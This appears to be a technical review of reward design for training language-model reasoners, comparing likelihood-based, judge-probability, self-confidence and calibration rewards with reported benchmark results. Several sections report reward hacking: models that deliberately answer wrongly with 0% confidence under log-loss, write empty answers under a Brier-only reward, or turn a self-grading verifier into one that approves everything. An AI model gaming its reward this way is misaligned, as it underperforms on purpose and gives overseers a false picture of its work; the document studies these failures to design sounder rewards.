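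The reduction in variance is small if the reasoning usually determines the answer. For example, if half of the sampled reasoning chains give the reference answer a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, sampling the answer accounts for only 4% of the variance in the reward.

The equality holds only if the verifier accepts exactly one string. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and, after sound reasoning, the model writes "8/5" 60% of the time and "1.6" the other 40%. A verifier that checks numerical equivalence would pass every answer, but VeriFree gives the reasoning a reward of 0.6. Reasoning that always led to "1.6" would get a reward near zero, as would reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

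Because the reward depends on the model's own parameters, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes useful reasoning more likely. The second term trains the model to give the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the answer's current probability. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the second term has a fixed weight of 1, which Zhou and colleagues suspect could promote poor reasoning. In their example, the reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, and a fixed weight would still train the model to answer 6.

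On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate language model as the verifier reached 47.0%, so VeriFree did about as well without running a second model.

### Long answers and the choice of formula

A product of token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token in a reference answer of $n$ tokens. The table compares four rewards for a short and a long answer when every token has probability 0.9. It also shows the rewards for the long answer after slightly better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.91.

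| Reward | Formula | 3 tokens at 0.9 | 200 tokens at 0.9 | 200 tokens at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.73 | 0.0000000007 | 0.000000006 |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.32 | −21.1 | −18.9 |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.094 |

The long answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Better reasoning makes it nine times as likely, which raises the plain probability reward by only 6 billionths but the log-probability by 2.2. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation, so its updates to the reasoning would be tiny here.

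Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the size of the update but would not space the advantages sensibly. Suppose four reasoning texts give each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 respectively. Using the answer's log-probability as the reward gives advantages of −1.35, −0.44, +0.45 and +1.34. Using its probability gives −0.67, −0.65, −0.41 and +1.72, so the update would discourage even the second-best text.

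### Meta's comparison of the variants

The broadest test of these formulas is *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, February 2026), by a team led by Meta. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have about 50,000 long answers each.

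One baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact-match check, which also gave a tenth of the full reward for a wrong answer in the right format. The other was supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning. The first four results columns below give accuracy on the short-answer datasets when the model always picks the most likely token. "Sampled" is the average accuracy over the same four set-ups when the model samples tokens from its own probabilities. Runs used groups of 32, and the reinforcement learning figures are averages over two seeds.

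| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 21.2% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 8.9–137 |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7% | 55.9% | 28.6% | 38.3% | 41.0% | 8.3–34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 56.5% | 31.8% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 5.9–15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 57.4% | 30.8% | 39.2% | 34.1% | 2.0–3.7 |
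| Log-probability | 43.3% | 56.8% | 32.4% | 37.9% | 30.7% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7% | 56.1% | 32.2% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 18.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 2.0–2.7 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the reference answer is under the model, averaged over the answer's tokens. A value of 1 means that the model gives every token a probability of 1, and a value of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/2, as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

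When the model always picked the most likely token, the probability-based rewards did about as well as the exact-match reward or slightly better, though most of the gaps are too small to interpret with two seeds. The differences were much larger when the model sampled. Models trained with the log-probability reward then scored about ten points lower than those trained with the exact-match reward, but their perplexity was far lower.

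Both results follow from the shape of the logarithm. Raising the probability of the reference answer from 1% to 2% increases its log-probability as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, whereas plain probability rewards the second change fifty times as much. A model trained on the logarithm therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. If it puts 40% on the right answer and 30% on each of two others, its most probable answer is correct, but a sampled answer is correct only 40% of the time. A model trained on plain probability or exact matches loses little by being confidently wrong, so it concentrates on one answer.

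The baseline's verifier accepted only exact matches in training and testing. A verifier that also accepted equivalent answers might have produced a stronger baseline, so these results are better evidence about reward formulas than about whether to replace a good verifier.

The team could not measure accuracy on long answers, so it compared perplexity. Each cell below gives the perplexity, then the average reasoning length in tokens, including a few formatting tokens.

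| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

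With plain probability as the reward, the model learned nothing from the proofs, as expected. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. That is a little too strong, since mean token probability came within 0.03 of log-probability on every long-answer test and gave better sampled accuracy on short answers.

The larger problem is that the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. A model that writes only 5 to 17 tokens of reasoning before a long answer is in effect doing supervised fine-tuning. Nobody judged the quality of the proofs that the models wrote themselves. Low perplexity on a reference proof means that the model assigns high probability to its wording, which is weak evidence that it can prove theorems.

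### Why the reasoning disappeared

Before training, longer reasoning on a given question tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this on 100 problems per dataset, with 1,000 reasoning texts for each problem. Training on log-probability therefore shortens the reasoning at first. The length later recovered on problems with short answers but not on those with long answers.

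A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for short reasoning both kept the reasoning longer, but made the reference answers less likely. The team also tried first training the model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final result only matched supervised fine-tuning.

Part of the explanation may be how the model scores a long answer. It predicts the hundredth token of a proof from the previous 99, which already reveal most of the proof's plan, so prior reasoning can help mainly with the first few steps. The team also suggests that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally as it goes. A three-token answer provides neither the plan nor the room to reason.

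More training may also be needed. JEPO, a method that Tang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers in their own experiments, with about ten times as much training. It takes the logarithm after averaging over the group:

$$R_{\mathrm{JEPO}} = \log\left(\frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_G}{G}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the reference answer after the $i$-th reasoning text. If one text gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average log-probability is −3.5, while JEPO's reward is −0.8, so one very poor text lowers JEPO's reward less. On the short-answer datasets, with groups of four, JEPO's sampled accuracy averaged 31.2%, compared with 26.5% for the log-probability reward, but the two were close when the models always picked the most likely token. In the Meta experiments on long answers, models trained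 with JEPO also lost most of their reasoning.

### Mean token probability and credit for single tokens

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities rather than their product, because a single unexpected word can make the product very small. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. The mean therefore changes less when the reference answer uses an unexpected synonym, but also when a word decides whether the answer is correct. In a 20-token answer, raising the probability of "not" from 0 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the mean.

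RLPR makes two further changes. It subtracts the score $r'$ that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and clips the result:

$$\hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

It also drops prompts whose rewards vary little within the group, using a threshold that tracks the average variation during training. The subtraction can't do much by itself in GRPO, because $r'$ is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels with the group mean. Any benefit must come mostly from the clipping, which sets the reward to zero when the reasoning makes the reference answer less likely than it would be with no reasoning. Removing both the subtraction and the clipping lowered the score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a maths benchmark.

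Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 prompts from subjects other than mathematics. These are average scores over seven reasoning benchmarks, three of them mathematical:

| Training | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based verifier | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters | – | – | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4 |
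| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

The Llama result is the most persuasive, since RLPR leads the rule-based verifier by only about a point on the other two models. The setting also favours RLPR, because rules do badly on free-form answers. The VeriFree figure comes from Yu and colleagues' own rerun of that method.

Replacing the mean with the answer's likelihood lowered scores by about 22 points on both TheoremQA and Minerva and left the model worse than before training. The filter may have enlarged the drop, because likelihoods of long answers hardly vary in absolute terms and would fail a common threshold. VeriFree avoids this problem by training only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

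In May 2026, Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, combined the log-probability reward with separate credit for each token of the reasoning. Their method shows the model the correct answer and asks how likely each reasoning token now looks compared with its probability under the reference model, which hasn't seen the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better than others in the same text get more credit. If $A$ is the response's advantage, token $t$ gets

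$$A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,\omega_t$$

where $\omega_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With the best setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, a token's advantage changes by at most 10% and never changes sign.

The main comparison covers seven maths and science benchmarks and four general ones:

| Training | Maths and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Exact-match reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
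| GeneralThinker | 34.0% | 37.0% |

Log-probability alone tied with the exact-match reward on maths and science and beat it on all four general benchmarks, which is consistent with the Meta team's short-answer results. The evidence for per-token credit is weaker. More than half of GeneralThinker's lead on maths and science comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a ten-point gain there means four more correct answers. Without the clipping and the limit on sign changes, per-token credit made training unstable and lowered the average on the general benchmarks to 34.3%.

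### The probability of a judge's verdict

All of these methods need a reference answer that the model could plausibly write. A judge model can compare meanings instead of strings. If it answers "correct" or "incorrect", its probability for that word can serve as a graded reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a version by Su and colleagues in which the judge also sees the reference answer:

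$$r = \begin{cases} P(\text{correct}) & \text{if the judge answers "correct"} \\ 1 - P(\text{incorrect}) & \text{if it answers "incorrect"} \end{cases}$$

If the judge never gives any other verdict, both lines equal $P(\text{correct})$. The reward is then the average of the judge's sampled verdicts, just as VeriFree's reward is the average of an exact-match check.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, apply the idea to scores. The judge rates a response on a scale with $G$ levels, and the reward is the expected score instead of the most likely one:

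$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(g)\,\phi(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the judge's probability for level $g$ and $\phi(g)$ is that level's value. A judge that assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 gives a score of 4.4, while one that assigns 90% to a 4 and 10% to a 5 gives 4.1. Both would normally report a 4. Kwok and colleagues use 20 levels and average over repeated judgements and over separate criteria.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, while their expected scores never tied. Choosing the attempt with the higher expected score identified the successful one 74.7% of the time with a single judgement and 77.5% with an average of 16.

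A tie-free score isn't always a better reward, however. Kwok and colleagues had the judge compare one correct and one incorrect attempt 100 times:

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge never ranked a pair of attempts in the wrong order, because it scored almost every pair as a tie. The expected scores are more useful for choosing one attempt, but in reinforcement learning a reversed pair does more harm than a tie. The extra signal from expected scores helps only if training averages over enough comparisons.

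In reinforcement learning, the gains over sparse rewards varied by task. On a simulated robot task with a ketchup bottle, adding the judge's running estimate of progress to the success signal reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps, averaged over five seeds. Final success rose from 69% to 76%. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, the usual rewards for correctness and format were supplemented with a comparison of the reasoning in different responses, based on the judge's scores. Training needed about 10% fewer steps, over three seeds. The smaller gain makes sense, because a maths checker already gives a clear signal whenever a group of responses contains both right and wrong answers.

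*Soft-SVeRL* (May 2026) also uses a language model's verdicts but not its token probabilities. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, and a verifier answers each question one or more times. The share of "yes" answers to a question serves as an estimated probability, and the item passes if that share reaches a threshold. The reward is the fraction of items that pass.

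The gains were large. After 500 steps with a 120-billion-parameter verifier, the 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B rose from 73.9% to 85.0% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Rewards from the exact rules reached 88.9%. Compared with a single verdict on the whole response, the checklist helped only with the weaker verifier:

| Verifier | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 80.8% | 84.2% |
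| 120 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The strength of the verifier's signal, $1-a-b$ in the notation used for binary rewards, doesn't fully explain this. Measured against the exact rules, the smaller verifier's signal was 0.14 for single verdicts and 0.59 for checklist items. The larger verifier's was 0.26 and 0.57, so on this measure the checklist should still win clearly. The paper's explanation is that a single verdict also takes into account the content of an answer, which the rules ignore. Some of the apparent errors in single verdicts may therefore be reasonable judgements.

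### Confidence without a reference

Rewarding the model for its own confidence requires the fewest resources, since it needs no reference answer, verifier or second model. Some methods measure confidence by the probability of the sampled response, others by the entropy of the next-token distribution, and others by the agreement among several answers.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward is the probability of whichever answer it samples. The expected reward is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. Training raises it by moving probability to the first answer, until the model always gives that answer and the reward is 1. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% if the first is correct but falls from 30% to zero if the second is. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the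 probability, the expected reward is the negative of the entropy, so maximising it is the same as minimising entropy.

This is why researchers speak of "sharpening". In the example, training can at best raise the model's accuracy on single samples to the accuracy of its most common answer. In their review of earlier work, Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues that self-rewarding can only sharpen what the base model already covers, not create new information. They also warn that such rewards tend to end in reward hacking or a collapse in diversity. The collapse also stops further learning under GRPO, since identical answers have no advantage over one another.

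Sharpening can still improve scores substantially. Yu and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the MATH-500 questions, without their answers, using TTRL, which treats the majority answer as correct. It scored 82.1% on those questions, compared with 63.0% for the base model. Its average over all seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 50.4, close to the 52.6 from training with a rule-based verifier. But Qwen models have also improved greatly with random rewards, and Yu and colleagues note that minimising entropy helps only certain model families.

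*Soft-SVeRL* presents the clearest evidence of collapse, in runs where the model graded its own responses. The generator and verifier shared parameters, so training could raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier more lenient. The verifier drifted towards answering "yes" to everything, and accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

Using a frozen copy of the original model as the verifier prevented the collapse but produced no improvement, and the score was 73.8% after 200 steps. The shared model improved to 77.0% after 100 steps once the team added labelled examples of correct verdicts, fresh examples from the current model, eight votes per item and a penalty for "yes" verdicts on failed responses. The labels are outside information, so this result doesn't show that a model can improve by relying only on its own verdicts.

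### Whether these probabilities are calibrated

Yang and colleagues define probability-based rewards as calibrated likelihoods or confidence scores. VeriFree's reward is calibrated for one narrow event, the model writing exactly the reference answer. If the model gives that string a probability of 0.7, it will by construction produce it in 70% of sampled answers.

The same number usually underestimates the probability that the answer is *correct*, because it leaves out every valid paraphrase. A model might write a sound proof every time and still give the reference proof a probability of 7 in 10 billion. Mean token probability is the chance of reproducing a randomly chosen token of the reference, given all the earlier tokens. A log-probability isn't a probability, but exponentiating it gives one.

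RLPR's reward, the mean token probability, separates good responses from bad ones. Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 100 prompts, then measured how often a correct response scored above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. On general questions, a rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69, while the mean token probability did at least 20% better than the trained verifier. This measure depends only on how the responses are ranked, so halving every reward would not change it.

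A judge's $P(\text{correct})$ needs the same caution, because it is the probability that the judge says "correct", and this can saturate. Kwok and colleagues found that a robot reward based on the probability of "true" jumped to 1.0 almost immediately, even in attempts that later failed. Their own method's win probabilities can't be calibrated at the extremes either. The method rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the best possible score has only a 73% win probability against the worst.

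Much of this miscalibration is harmless in GRPO, because normalisation cancels any error that scales all the rewards for a prompt by the same factor. Miscalibration does damage when it differs between responses, for example when only one of two sound answers resembles the reference. It also does damage when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts.

Calibrating probabilities to correctness requires comparing them with known outcomes, but a small number of outcomes may be enough. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) corrected a judge model for bias and calibrated it with about a hundred labels. Training on the resulting probabilities, without reference answers, improved a model by 4.65 points on MATH-500, the same gain as training with the answer key. On problems that the model mostly failed, the probabilities were no longer calibrated, and the reward did worse than the answer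 key.

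## Calibration of the trained model and of the reward

A trained model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model is calibrated if, when its scores imply that 80% of people would prefer one response, about 80% do. Either the trained model or the reward can be calibrated without the other. For example, a maths checker that makes no errors is perfectly calibrated, because every answer it scores as 1 is correct, but a model trained on those scores may still express certainty about every answer it gives.

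### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\, \big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of $(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

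Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The third model has a better Brier score because that score also depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

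The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$.

### Why correctness rewards encourage guessing

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that under pass/fail grading, whatever a model believes about which answers are correct, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

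A correctness reward explains why a model would answer instead of abstaining, but not why it would state high confidence. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model could guess, say it is 10% sure and receive the same reward. Training on this reward therefore doesn't encourage accurate statements of confidence, and any overconfidence the model already has can persist.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

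Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a remedy called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns −0.01. Subtracting the expected squared error from the expected correctness $p$ gives

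$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other proper scoring rules can break this second property. The logarithmic rule, or log-loss, gives $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With the same reward of 1 for correctness, an honest answer earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average:

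| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Correctness with log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log-loss on its stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given at 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence gets 0. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose unless its chance of being correct is at least about 65%.

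Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a correct answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest answer earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. If the rule is proper, a small change in the stated confidence makes no difference at $q = p$, so only the change in the chance of success matters:

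$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

A better answer therefore gets at least as much reward as a worse one if, at every confidence level, a correct answer is rewarded at least as much as an incorrect one. The difference between these two rewards is smallest near $q = 0$. RLCR just meets the condition because both rewards are 0 there. Log-loss fails because a correct answer given with nearly 0% confidence gets a huge penalty. The squared error also fails if its weight is more than 1. At a weight of 2, for example, an answer with honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%.

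Damani and colleagues tested the failure of log-loss on a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model may also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with log-loss almost always did this, so its ECE was perfect but its accuracy was zero. RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-loss model did not collapse in this way and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But Tan and colleagues report that selective hacking, in which a model deliberately answers some questions wrong, can arise on practical datasets.

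Rewarding calibration without correctness can make a model less accurate. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a related failure when confidence is the share of other sampled answers that agree. If all the answers in a group differ and one is correct, every answer has an implied confidence of zero. The correct answer then gets a much lower calibration score than the wrong ones, so training discourages it. The paper's remedy is again to add a reward for correctness.

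### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The HotpotQA test questions included both paragraphs. The unfamiliar tasks were six other question sets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

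| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness has the scores we would expect if it always claimed 100% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC is 0.50. On HotpotQA, its ECE is lower than the untrained model's because its accuracy rose while its confidence stayed near the maximum.

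These experiments are stronger evidence that correctness rewards fail to correct overconfidence than that they cause it. The untrained model was already very overconfident. On unfamiliar tasks, training on correctness raised Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, but it made almost no difference for OLMo-2-7B (0.48 before and after) or Qwen3-8B (0.28 before, 0.29 after). RLCR lowered ECE to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

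Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from its reward. The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence, but giving it RLCR's instructions, including the request for an analysis, lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as the version with it.

The fall in ECE overstates the gain. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, not far above RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the classifier's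 was 0.58. RLCR also doesn't need a second model.

In a second experiment, the team trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On mathematics tests, RLCR scored 72.7% with an ECE of 0.10, while the correctness reward scored 72.9% with an ECE of 0.26. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR matched that AUROC after a short round of imitation on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model put stray numbers in place of its answers. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

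An average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and calibration varied widely between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where every method scored about 90%, the model trained only on correctness appeared well calibrated because the near-certainty it usually reported happened to be close to its accuracy.

### Abstention or stated confidence

A simpler option is to give abstaining its own reward. To train a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$, Kalai and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This teaches the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above the threshold, but not to distinguish an 80% chance from a 95% chance when both are on the same side of it.

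Stated confidence covers all thresholds at once. Tan and colleagues show that, apart from a constant for each outcome, every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted sum of these abstention schemes. A model that states confidence $q$ counts as answering under every threshold below $q$ and abstaining under the rest. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns

$$f(q) = \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

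and a wrong answer earns

$$g(q) = -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are the two RLCR rewards. The weights fall as $t$ rises, but high thresholds carry larger penalties, and the two effects balance so that an error of ten percentage points carries the same penalty anywhere on the scale. Other weights penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the trained models tended toward whichever was penalized less.

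Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with an abstention scheme that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Both models had an accuracy of 62.1% on HotpotQA, but the abstention model's ECE was 0.31. The test was harsh on the abstention model, because they told it never to abstain and asked it for a confidence score, which it had never learned to give. They also suggest that, more generally, a model that abstains on hard questions can't learn to solve them because it stops attempting them.

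Rewarding abstention can reduce wrong answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for an answer that is correct or openly uncertain. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of expert science questions. Of the PopQA questions it attempted, it got 40.2% right, compared with 22.3% before, and on GPQA it got 60.9% right, compared with 49.4%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so the model abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. A model could earn the full reward by never answering, but Qwen3-8B still attempted many questions. Giving a smaller reward for abstaining than for answering correctly removes the incentive to always abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of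 the abstention reward and finds that moderate values can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

I would use an abstention reward when the product has one fixed confidence threshold, as in a help desk that passes uncertain cases to a person. Stated confidence is more useful when users differ in how much risk they will accept.

### Five scoring rules for forecasting

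A model that forecasts an event states only a probability, so it can't choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. Log-loss is therefore safe from the hack described above, and the choice among proper scoring rules depends on how well a model learns from each one.

In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, using only information from before each event. They then tested it on 965 other questions, sampling five forecasts for each.

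The rules penalise mistakes differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 2.3 worse than a forecast of 10% under the logarithmic score, but only 0.17 worse under the Brier score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the forecast. Of the two Beta scores, Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

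| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five trained models improved on the untrained model, and the top four were too close to rank. The model trained with Beta(8,8) was noticeably worse on calibration. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so many good forecasts are low, and Beta(8,8) gives almost the same score to a forecast of 5% as to one of 15%. The main comparison used one training run per rule and the same learning rate throughout. When the team repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. A more stable difference was that the logarithmic model's forecasts contained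 less random variation, while the Brier model's made better use of relevant information.

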